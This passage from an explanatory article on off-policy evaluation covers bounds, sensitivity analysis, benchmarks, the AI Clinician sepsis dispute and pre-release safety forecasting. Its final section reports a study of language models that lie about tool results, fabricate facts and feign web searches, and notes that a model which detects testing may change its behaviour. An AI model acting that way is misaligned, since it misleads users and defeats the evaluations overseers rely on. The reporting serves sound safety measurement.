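where xⱼ runs over the supported situations in the log and d is the distance between two situations. If refunds had also resolved 80% of tickets at x = 0.9, that point alone would allow 0.7 to 0.9 at x = 0.8, and the two points together would leave 0.7 to 0.9. The analyst averages the bounds in the target policy's proportions and adds the part that the log identifies. Situations without support never tighten each other's bounds, so the calculation is quick even for large logs.

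These bounds need an accurate reward model only where the log has data, whereas the direct method relies on the model everywhere. Learning an accurate model can still take many records. Khan and colleagues prove that, with n records, the mean squared error of the best possible estimate of these bounds shrinks like n^(−2/(d+2)), up to a logarithmic factor, where d is now the number of features that describe a situation. With eight features, halving the mean squared error takes about 32 times as many records.

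Their first test used real measurements of yeast proteins with simulated decisions. Each action was a guess at a protein's class, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess. The target policy drew its guesses from a fitted model's probabilities, and the logging policy did the same after setting every probability below 0.05 to zero. The table shows how often, over 10,000 repetitions, the range contained the target policy's true value to within 0.01.

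| Slope limit L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| None (Manski's bounds) | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The low limits failed because the fitted model was steeper than they allow, and the method returns no range in that case. Data can therefore rule out a limit that is too strict. The limit of 5 did nearly as well as no limit, but it is a weak assumption. With each feature scaled from 0 to 1, it allows two proteins that differ by 0.2 on a single feature to have completely different success rates.

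Khan and colleagues also report that an earlier method's intervals were about one and a half times as wide as theirs. The comparison barely tests the smoothness assumption, because they had reduced every feature to 0 or 1. Any two different situations were therefore at least 1 apart, and the slope limit of 1 added no restriction beyond the reward scale. The difference in width comes from how the two methods handle sampling error.

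The second test used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose its featured article uniformly at random. Khan and colleagues selected records to imitate a more cautious logging policy, under which users with a low value on one feature saw only the articles expected to do well. They then evaluated policies that could show some of those users any article. Because the site had chosen articles at random, they could also estimate the true click rates.

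The reward model on its own overestimated the click rates. With L = 1, the smoothness ranges were 73.5% narrower than Manski's when 16.8% of the records had a gap in support, and 91.5% narrower when 4.3% did. For larger values of L, the ranges consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the random data.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) applied a related method to data from a workshop with 95 papers and the AAAI 2022 conference, which had 8,450. Both had assigned reviewers partly at random so that dishonest reviewers could not count on getting a friend's paper. Many alternative assignments still included reviewer-paper pairs that could never have occurred under that randomization.

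Saveski and colleagues bounded the missing outcomes using either a slope limit or *monotonicity*, the assumption that if one reviewer is at least as keen on a paper as another, and their own work matches it at least as well, their review will be at least as good. Both assumptions narrowed the ranges considerably. They found that giving more weight to the similarity between the paper and the reviewer's own publications would improve reviews, and that the randomness had reduced review quality very little. They measured quality by the reviewers' own ratings of their expertise and confidence, which may not match how useful the reviews were.

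### Actions taken in no situation

A slope limit helps only if somebody took the action in at least one situation. The old agent never closed an account, so there is no known average to start from, and the range for closures is again 0 to 1. Narrowing it requires an assumption that connects different actions.

Higbee's *Policy Learning with New Treatments* (2022) uses such an assumption for prices. In an experiment in rural Kenya, households could connect to the electricity grid for 0, 15, 25 or 35 thousand shillings. Higbee wanted to consider prices in steps of 2.5 thousand, most of which nobody had offered. He assumed that fewer households buy as the price rises, and that each further increase deters fewer households than the one before.

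As an invented example, suppose 40% of households buy at 15 thousand, 20% at 25 thousand and 10% at 35 thousand. At 20 thousand, the first assumption puts the share between 20% and 40%. The second narrows this to between 25% and 30%. The upper limit is halfway between the neighbouring shares, and the lower limit holds because demand must fall at least as fast between 20 and 25 thousand as it does between 25 and 35 thousand. Higbee's method recommended an untried price for more than 97% of the population, but this figure does not measure how households responded.

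Manski (2023) makes a similar argument about medicines in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*. If a medicine's benefit and side effects never decrease as the dose increases, the benefit and side effects of an untested dose lie between those of the tested doses on either side.

Prices and doses have a natural order, but replies, refunds and account closures don't. The owner might still accept that closures resolve no more tickets than standard replies do. The range for the new policy then narrows to 0.56–0.66, which still includes 0.58.

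### Allowing for unrecorded reasons

Bounds can also account for unrecorded confounders. *Sensitivity analysis* measures how far a conclusion would move if an unrecorded factor had influenced the choice of action by a stated amount. A common version, the *marginal sensitivity model*, limits how much that factor can change the odds of an action, which are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. Zhiqiang Tan introduced the model in 2006, and *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses it to learn policies from data with unrecorded confounders.

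Suppose that, according to the log, a customer had a 0.2 chance of a refund. The odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If they could be wrong by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, the true odds are between 0.125 and 0.5, and the true probability is between 1/9 and 1/3. The inverse-propensity weight was recorded as 5, but the true weight is between 3 and 9. In general, if the odds could be wrong by up to a factor of Λ, the true value of a recorded weight w is between 1 + (w − 1)/Λ and 1 + (w − 1)·Λ.

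If a random draw no longer decides which tickets get refunds, the estimate for the policy that refunds everybody becomes a range. The 200 logged refunds must still represent all 1,000 tickets, so their weights must add up to 1,000. In the worst case, each of the 20 failed refunds has a weight of 9, which leaves 820 for the successful ones and gives a success rate of 0.82. In the best case, each failure has a weight of 3, which leaves 940 and gives a rate of 0.94.

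| Largest error in the odds, Λ | Success rate if everybody gets a refund |
|---|---|
| 1 (no unrecorded reasons) | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 to 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.58 to 0.96 |
| No limit (Manski's bounds) | 0.18 to 0.98 |

A factor of 2 would not overturn the conclusion that refunding everybody beats the old policy's 0.58, but a factor of 5 could. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes it as common to ask how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away the result.

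In the earlier example of the supervisor who favoured friendly customers, the confounder was exactly that strong. Among the 420 customers whom a refund would not have satisfied, 20 got one and 400 didn't, so their odds of getting a refund were 0.05, a fifth of the recorded odds of 0.25. An analyst who had settled on a factor of 2 would have reported a range of 0.82 to 0.94, which excludes the true value of 0.58.

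Other methods limit the confounding differently. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) allows any degree of confounding, but only in a limited share of the population. If that share is 10%, its formula gives a range of 0.81 to 0.98 for the value of refunding everybody. Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, assume that people belong to a finite number of hidden types. Jun and Zincenko's range is the same as a version of Manski's bounds when the number of types is above a certain threshold, and strictly narrower when it is below.

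The marginal sensitivity model can't help with closures, because multiplying odds of zero by any constant still gives zero. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) covers cases where confounding and missing support occur together, which requires a second constant. Long runs are also difficult because the range of possible weights widens with each decision. If each weight in a run of ten decisions could be between 0.6 and 1.8 times its recorded value, as with the refunds above, the product could be between 0.006 and 357 times its recorded value.

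### Who chooses the constant

The data can't determine L or Λ. The steepest slope in the supported region gives a minimum for L, but outcomes may change faster outside that region. The slope also depends on how the analyst measures distance between situations, and Khan and colleagues warn that with very many features most situations are far apart, which makes the bounds loose. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* leaves the choice of Λ to policymakers, based on their prior beliefs about how strong the confounding is. Even experts find these values hard to choose, and Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, call their own choice of slope limits "admittedly ad hoc".

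Someone who wants to deploy a new policy has a reason to choose a small constant. Khan and colleagues suggest that the owner instead state what the policy has to achieve, and the analyst find the largest constant for which the bounds guarantee it. In the Yahoo test, one policy was guaranteed a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as L was at most 0.5. People who know the users can then debate whether 0.5 is believable. The same calculation gave the factor of 5 for refunds and the 10% success rate for closures.

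### The objection that bounds are too wide

Statisticians have long complained that such ranges are too wide to use. Manski recounts that in 1954 Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a worst-case allowance for people who don't answer surveys. By 1977 Cochran had decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

Manski argues that a narrow range is no better than a wide one if nobody has good reason to believe the assumption that narrows it. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. People who disagree about the stronger assumptions can still agree on the wide range and see which assumption would narrow it.

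Wide ranges can also combine into a narrower one. In Manski's example, three doctors' records give ranges of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1 for the probability of survival under a treatment. If the three doctors' patients have the same chance of surviving, that chance must be between 0.5 and 0.6. Even a single wide range can settle a comparison if the alternative's value lies outside it. The range for the policy with closures doesn't settle whether it beats the old policy. But with the random draw restored, refunding every ticket is worth about 0.9, so on this reward scale it beats the policy with closures however well closures work.

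### Choosing when the range includes both answers

Suppose refunding everybody is too expensive, and the owner must choose between the old policy and the one with closures. The *maximin* rule picks the option with the best worst case, which is the old policy, since its worst case is 0.58 and the other's is 0.56. Higbee objects that this rule never adopts a new action unless that action is certain to be better.

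An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best choice the owner could have made knowing the truth. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | Regret if closures never work | Regret if closures always work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old policy | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Switch completely | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Switch on 90% of tickets | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

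If the owner has to treat all tickets alike, minimax regret favours switching. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) shows that, in a choice between treating and not treating, the rule often reduces to using the midpoint of the bounds, which here is 0.66, above 0.58. If the owner can divide the tickets, they would send 90% to the new policy under Manski's formula, which makes the two possible regrets equal.

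This recommendation relies on the possibility that closures resolve every ticket, which nobody would expect. If they could resolve at most 15%, the largest regret from keeping the old policy would be 0.01, and under the rule, the owner would keep it. The upper bound therefore needs as much scrutiny as the lower one. An owner who is willing to assign probabilities can skip both rules and switch if the expected success rate of closures is above 10%, but cannot use the log to correct those probabilities.

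*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of this field, also covers rules that take sampling error into account. Qiu and Stoye work through a case in which the true effect may differ from the measurable one by up to k in either direction, and the estimate of the measurable effect has a standard error of σ. If k is less than about 1.25σ, the minimax-regret decision depends only on the sign of the estimate. If k is larger, the rule randomises when the estimate is close to zero. Qiu and Stoye admit that this may be controversial, since it can mean treating similar people differently.

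Their example is whether the Colombian government should raise the ability threshold above which students receive a college subsidy. The data show the subsidy's effect on students at the threshold, and a slope limit extends it to those further above. Qiu and Stoye estimate that raising the threshold would lose about $6,400 for each student who no longer qualified. For most of the increases and slope limits they tried, their rule left the threshold unchanged. With the largest increase and the loosest slope limit, the estimate could be wrong by $12,237 in either direction, and the rule raised the threshold with probability 0.24.

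If a closure can cause a severe loss of 50 units, the largest regret from switching completely is 10.02, so an owner who must treat all tickets alike should keep the old policy. An owner who can divide the tickets would send about 1.8% of them to the new policy. Out of 1,000 tickets, that is about 18, of which three or four would be closed, and any of those closures could lose the major client. The calculation also assumes that the owner has to decide now, although waiting can have value when a closure can't be undone. But if the owner sends those tickets now, choosing them at random, the log will contain its first closures.

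## Checking estimates against randomised experiments

Researchers normally can't check an off-policy estimate against the true value, because nobody has run the target policy. To find out how far they can trust an estimator, they test it in cases where they can learn the true value another way. They hide outcomes they already know, compare logs from two policies that ran side by side, run every policy in a simulator, or give the new policy to a random share of real users.

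### Logs made from labelled data

The easiest test to run uses classification data, such as photographs with a known category. The researcher treats each photograph as a situation and each category as an action, with a reward of 1 for the right category and 0 otherwise. The label determines the reward for every action, so the table of potential outcomes has no gaps. The researcher then chooses a logging policy, keeps only the reward for the action that policy draws for each photograph, and gives the estimator this partial log. A target policy's true value is its average reward on the full table.

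Sachdeva and colleagues' test on photographs and Khan and colleagues' test on yeast proteins both used this design. It suits the study of missing support because a researcher can remove an action from the log and still know what reward it would have produced. It can't show how well an estimator performs when people react to the policy, or when there are unrecorded confounders, unless the researcher adds some. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) call such tests unrealistic because nothing guarantees that the simulated conditions resemble a real service.

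*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) ranked policies from simulated trial records, then ran the same policies in a simulator with the same reward probabilities. Policies that adapted to each person beat fixed ones when people responded differently to the actions, but gained little when people responded similarly. A good match between the ranking and the simulation is evidence for the estimator, but not for the assumption that real customers behave like the simulated ones.

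### Two policies on one website

For a test with real users, Saito and colleagues published the Open Bandit Dataset, which contains logs from two policies that recommended clothes on the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN for seven days in November 2019. One policy picked items uniformly at random, and the other learned from earlier clicks. The site randomly chose which policy served each page view. The dataset includes the propensities for both policies.

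Each estimator used only the learning policy's log to estimate the random policy's click rate. The estimate was then compared with the click rate in the random policy's own log, which was 0.35% in the campaign covering all items and 0.51% in the men's items campaign. The table shows the typical error in percentage points (the root mean squared error over 200 resampled logs).

| Estimator | All items, 10,000 records | All items, 300,000 records | Men's items, 10,000 records | Men's items, 300,000 records |
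|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.190 | 0.049 | 0.368 | 0.079 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.164 | 0.051 | 0.366 | 0.064 |
| Direct method | 0.080 | 0.103 | 0.304 | 0.077 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.375 | 0.061 |
| Doubly robust with shrunken weights | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.373 | 0.046 |

With 300,000 records, the best estimator was off by about 9% of the true click rate in both campaigns. That is accurate enough to tell the two policies apart in the all-items campaign, where the learning policy's click rate was 0.50%. With 10,000 records, every estimate for the men's campaign was off by about 60% or more. The direct method was the most accurate estimator on the small men's log but the least accurate on the large all-items log. In the all-items campaign, thirty times as much data did not reduce its error.

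The winning estimator also needs a setting for how strongly to shrink large weights. On all items, the best setting gave an error of 0.025 points and the worst gave 0.096. An automatic tuning method, which had no access to the true click rate, chose a setting with an error of 0.032. An owner with a single log would have to rely on such a method, and would not know how much less accurate the chosen setting was than the best one.

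This dataset can't test estimates for untried actions, because both policies gave every item some chance of appearing. It also covers only two policies. Both served the same site during the same week, so if users gradually lost interest because of poor recommendations, this would affect both logs. The true value is uncertain by about 0.01 points, which is small compared with most of the errors in the table.

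### Simulated robots

For long sequences of decisions, researchers often use simulated machines, which they can run as often as they like. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark called DOPE from tasks for these machines. The easiest task is swinging up a pole on a cart, and among the hardest is making a humanoid body run. Each task comes with logged data and between 10 and 96 target policies. The researchers ran every policy at least 1,000 times to find its true value.

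The estimators were scored by absolute error, rank correlation and regret. Regret here is the value lost by picking the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best policy.

Half of the benchmark offers favourable conditions, because its logs come from programs that tried many actions while learning, and its target policies learned from those same logs. The other half uses narrower logs, such as human demonstrations, and most of its target policies learned elsewhere. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the favourable half and 0.25 in the other. No method came close to a perfect score on any of the three measures.

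The best method depended on the measure. In the harder half, fitted Q evaluation had the lowest absolute error, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ranked the policies better. When a simulated walking robot had to cross a maze, no method had a low absolute error, and only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero. On some of the easier tasks, fitted Q evaluation greatly overestimated the value of bad policies, while a learned simulator gave all the policies similar values.

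These results are five years old, and newer methods may do better. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) still uses the same kind of test, with ten policies of varying ability per task. The dependence on closeness to the log had also appeared before DOPE, in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Rank correlations there were above 0.9 on most tasks for policies that had learned to stay near the logged behaviour, but quite low on the hardest tasks for a learning method without that restraint.

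DOPE also understates how accurate importance sampling can be, because its estimators must use estimated propensities. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) uses the true propensities and reports more accurate results for importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator. So an owner whose software records the probabilities of its actions should not choose a method from DOPE's ranking alone.

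### Live A/B tests

An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to the old policy or the new one and compares the average outcomes. It exposes errors that the other designs can miss, because real users receive the new actions, even those absent from the log, and the test records what happens in later turns. It can't measure effects that appear after it ends.

Economists have compared estimates with experiments since 1986, when Robert LaLonde found that standard statistical methods did not reproduce the result of a job-training programme's randomised trial. Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba later argued from the same data that such methods can work when the groups overlap enough and no unrecorded factor affects the outcome. Off-policy estimates depend on the same two conditions.

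Companies have made similar comparisons with their own logs, but Saito and colleagues point out that outsiders can't reproduce results from private data. A fair comparison also has to account for how the company chose the policies it tested. Suppose ten candidates each have a true value of 0.60, and each IPS estimate has a standard error of 0.034. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.65 on average. If the company tests only that candidate, the live result will probably be lower than the estimate, even though the estimator is unbiased. Testing a few candidates with middling estimates as well would help distinguish this selection effect from a real fault.

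Some recent research uses off-policy weights to improve A/B tests rather than to check the estimates. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses the fact that two policies often choose the same action. If both versions of the service agent would probably have offered a refund on a ticket, the ticket's outcome is informative about both, whichever one handled it. The method greatly reduces the mean squared error when the policies are similar, and gives the ordinary difference between the two averages when they have no useful overlap. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) and *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) also combine A/B testing with off-policy estimation.

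### The AI Clinician

A well-known dispute over off-policy evaluation concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Intensive-care doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a program that had learned doses of both from hospital records. They reported that the value of its choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians' choices. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the program would have chosen.

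The amount of data was part of the system's appeal. In an announcement by Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre involved in the work, senior author Aldo Faisal said that an intensive-care doctor sees about 15,000 patients in a career, whereas the system had data on nearly 100,000.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) examined how many patients count in this kind of evaluation. They trained their own sepsis policy rather than testing the AI Clinician. Their data covered 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records that the AI Clinician had also learned from. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 dose combinations. The reward came only at the end and depended on whether the patient survived.

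Their policy always chose a single combination, so importance sampling gave a weight of zero to any patient whose doctors had departed from it even once. The average stay had 13 decisions. If doctors agreed with the policy 70% of the time, independently at each decision, they would agree at all 13 in only about 1% of stays. Among the 3,855 patients set aside for testing, an average of 25 had a weight above zero. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, the figure was only 167.

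Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size. The formula based on squared weights gives the same number if the remaining patients have equal weights, and a smaller one otherwise. The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 decisions, or about 15 hours, so the estimate was weak evidence about patients who needed days of treatment.

The researchers then evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. One of the self-normalised estimators gave it a higher value than every other policy, including the doctors' own. The only patients whose treatment matched it were less ill to begin with. The log had no comparable untreated patients who were severely ill, so the weighting could not correct for the difference.

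Replacing the weights with a fitted model gave a different kind of error. The doctors' policy was worth about 30 and a death rate of zero would be worth about 50, but the model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. To be worth that much, the policy would have needed to save every patient and also cut the average stay by more than half.

Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument from matching doses by plotting mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose their policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but the curves had the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot. Low mortality among patients with matching doses is therefore weak evidence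 for the AI Clinician too.

The critique shows that an evaluation of this kind can't settle whether the AI Clinician's recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions, but it doesn't prove that the recommendations were bad. Komorowski and Faisal also co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which concludes that such records are most reliable for refining existing practice and less so for discovering new treatments.

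### What followed

The Imperial team planned to try the system in British hospitals. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) first examined it against four predefined clinical hazards. The protocol for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) describes a passive evaluation. According to a trial listing on Syfrah, the system ran in "shadow mode": off-duty doctors reviewed batches of patient data, with no effect on anyone's care. The next study would run it in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units.

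The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* (2023) lists 64 participants and a planned end date of June 2023 for that bedside study. A copy from June 2026 still lists the study's status as unknown, with no update since February 2023. Even if all 64 participants were patients, a death rate of 21%, as in Gottesman and colleagues' data, would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The study is also observational, so it would not provide a randomised comparison of survival.

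Researchers continue to evaluate sepsis policies on old records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tested several policies on 500 patients. For a random policy and one of the learned policies, the doubly robust estimate was negative and the fitted Q estimate was positive. One policy built on a language model had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment under both methods, but the effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from the doctors' behaviour. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used 6,928 patients and repeated its calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of the data. Resampling measures how much the result depends on which patients are in the log, but it can't add patients whose treatment matches the new policy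 if the log has none.

Other researchers use different checks. *EHR-MPC* (2026) adds a simulator test and acknowledges that it depends on how faithful the simulator is. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) rules out tests on live patients and reports, among other measures, how often its policy agrees with doctors. Agreement makes a policy easier to evaluate but doesn't show that it is better. In *ClinSDT* (2026), 4.84% of the new policy's actions fell outside the logged distribution. That rate is low for a single decision, but if such actions occurred independently, nearly half of all 13-decision stays would include at least one.

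### Checks for an owner without the true value

An owner who can't yet run an experiment can still look for signs of trouble in the log. The table lists five checks and what each would miss.

| Check | Warning sign | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | Far from 1 | Unrecorded confounders, or propensity errors that cancel out |
| Effective sample size | A small number, or a small share of the log | Missing support, confounding or a biased reward model |
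| Share of target actions without support | Above zero | Whether those actions would work |
| The logging policy's own value | The estimate differs from the logged average | Errors about actions that are rare or absent in the log |
| Negative control | An apparent effect on something the policy could not have changed | Confounders unrelated to the control |

An average weight below 1 can mean missing support or wrong propensities. In long runs it can also happen by chance, as in the 50-step example with the 80/20 target, where the log probably won't contain the runs with the largest weights.

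The share of unsupported actions is easy to calculate when the software recorded its probabilities. If people made the decisions, the owner has to estimate the probabilities. A fitted model may give a small positive probability to actions that nobody would ever have taken, so that the share appears to be zero.

The owner can test an estimator by treating the logging policy as the target policy and comparing the estimate with the logged value. The smoothed reward model from the earlier examples gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, which doesn't match the logged 0.58. IPS with recorded propensities always passes because every weight is 1, so passing doesn't show that its weights for a new policy will be reliable. If the owner has a second log from an earlier policy, estimating that policy's value is a harder test.

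A *negative control* is a case where the owner already knows there is no effect. A new policy can't change what a customer complained about before the policy acted, so reweighting should leave the mix of complaints unchanged. The earlier check on the log from human staff, which averaged the weights for each type of complaint, relied on this. But if staff also favoured friendly customers, and friendliness was unrelated to the type of complaint, the mix would still look right and the owner would not notice the bias.

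Testing the estimator on deliberately bad policies can also help. An estimator that prefers never treating patients has failed, as Gottesman and colleagues found, but one that rejects such a policy may still misjudge two sensible ones. None of these checks can reveal how customers would change their behaviour if the new policy became permanent.

### Randomising on purpose

The direct way to fix missing support is to take the action. The owner lets the agent close a small share of accounts at random and records the probability of closure. Random selection matters because staff might otherwise pick customers who would not object.

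The number of trials depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a success rate p, the 95% margin of error after n independent trials is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The margin of error is widest at p = 0.5. To keep it within 5 percentage points, n must be at least 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², which is 384.2, so 385 trials are enough whatever the true rate. If the agent closes an account in 1% of tickets, collecting 385 trials will take about 38,500 tickets.

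| Aim, at 95% confidence | Trials |
|---|---|
| One success rate within 5 points | 385 |
| One success rate within 2.5 points | 1,537 |
| One success rate within 1 point | 9,604 |
| The difference between two actions within 5 points | 769 of each |

For the policy that closes 20% of accounts, a margin of 5 points on the success rate of closures adds only 1 point of uncertainty to the policy's value. The earlier range of 0.56 to 0.76 would shrink to about 2 points wide, apart from sampling error in the other actions. The owner may need far fewer trials to choose between the two policies, since the new one is better if closures resolve more than 10% of tickets. If 9 of the first 30 closures succeeded, the owner could already be fairly confident that the new policy is better, because a true rate of 10% would produce 9 or more successes in only about one of every 500 sets of 30 closures.

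Running the target policy has a larger advantage over reweighting old runs when the runs are long. The owner needs 385 complete runs of the target policy to estimate its success rate to within 5 percentage points, whether each run has one step or fifty. Reweighting would take billions of old runs for the 80/20 policy in the 50-step example.

In the ZOZOTOWN campaign for all items, the random policy served about a tenth of page views. Based on the two policies' recorded click rates, this lost the site roughly 2,100 clicks in a week, or 3% of what it would have had if the learning policy had served every page. A company can limit such losses by randomising only for a limited period. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (Kato and Kaneko, 2020) combines data from periods with different action probabilities, and allows an action to have zero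 probability in some of them.

A success rate from such a trial applies only to the kinds of tickets included in the draw. If the owner excludes business customers for safety, the trial provides no direct evidence about closing their accounts. To estimate separate rates for two complaint types, the owner would need 385 closures for each type.

### When one failure is too many

A customer who gets the wrong standard reply can write again, so the owner can accept many failures in return for a good estimate. The owner can accept fewer if one closure could lose a major client for good. If that happens in 1% of closures, a trial of 385 closures has a 98% chance of causing at least one such loss. At 0.1%, the chance is still 32%.

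A trial with no losses would not prove that losses are very rare either. After 385 safe closures, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a loss is about 0.8%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe closures. If the true probability were 0.1%, a trial of that size would have a 95% chance of causing at least one loss.

Some dangerous experiments can still be run. Hospitals run randomised trials in which patients may die, but patients or their representatives normally give consent, doctors are unsure which treatment is better, and an independent committee can stop the trial early. These safeguards limit how many people are harmed, but they are of little use if the first failure is already unacceptable, such as when an agent deletes the only copy of a company's records, or if the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

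The owner can try a milder action first, such as suspending an account for a day. That trial would measure how customers respond to a suspension, but the owner would still have to assume that they respond similarly to a permanent closure. In shadow mode, the agent recommends closures but nobody carries them out. This lets staff spot absurd recommendations at no risk to customers, though the column for Y(close) stays empty.

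## Re-running logged situations with a new model

Shadow mode needs live tickets, but the owner can do something similar with old ones. They cut a logged conversation off just after a customer's message, keep the part before the cut (the *prefix*), and let the new agent write the next reply. The agent responds to a real customer's words, and nobody receives its reply.

In a re-run, the new model acts in the logged situation, so the evaluation doesn't need the model's action probabilities or logged records of the actions it would take, both of which reweighting requires. This suits language models, whose exact replies almost never appear in an old log.

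Suppose the owner re-runs 1,000 tickets, and the new agent closes the account on 200 of them, sends a standard reply on 400 and offers a refund on 400. The owner now knows that the new agent closes the account on about 20% of tickets, give or take 2.5 points, and can read what it wrote each time. But the customers in the log were answering the old agent, so there is still no record of how anyone responds to a closure. The new agent's success rate could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.76, the same range as before.

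For some questions, this gap doesn't matter. The owner may want to know whether the agent insults customers, or claims to have checked an order that it never opened. Someone who reads the reply and its context can judge either one without knowing what happened next. The reward then depends only on the situation and the action, so the analyst can score any action, including one that the old agent never took. Reading the reply isn't enough to tell whether closing a ticket resolves it, because that depends on the customer.

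### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used re-runs to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. The researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. They pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
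2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. Another language model labels each response, using a fixed prompt for each category of misbehaviour. The share of responses with a label is the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers label real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

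They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They excluded some conversations, including those from business accounts and those with attached files. Of the 20 categories, 11 covered disallowed content such as harassment, and most of the rest covered dishonest behaviour such as lying about a tool's results.

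Real prefixes also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, and knowing this could change its behaviour. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. For six groups of traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 cases, and the existing test in 7. Three of the existing test's six misses were for extremism, where it found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change.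 Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16.

A simpler alternative to simulation is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the simulation was better overall than this assumption (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts, and the simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories. Its multiplicative error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change a lot, so an owner can't use the simulation only where it does well.

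The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, as incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Old model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

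The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall, and they rose. The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a fall here too, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

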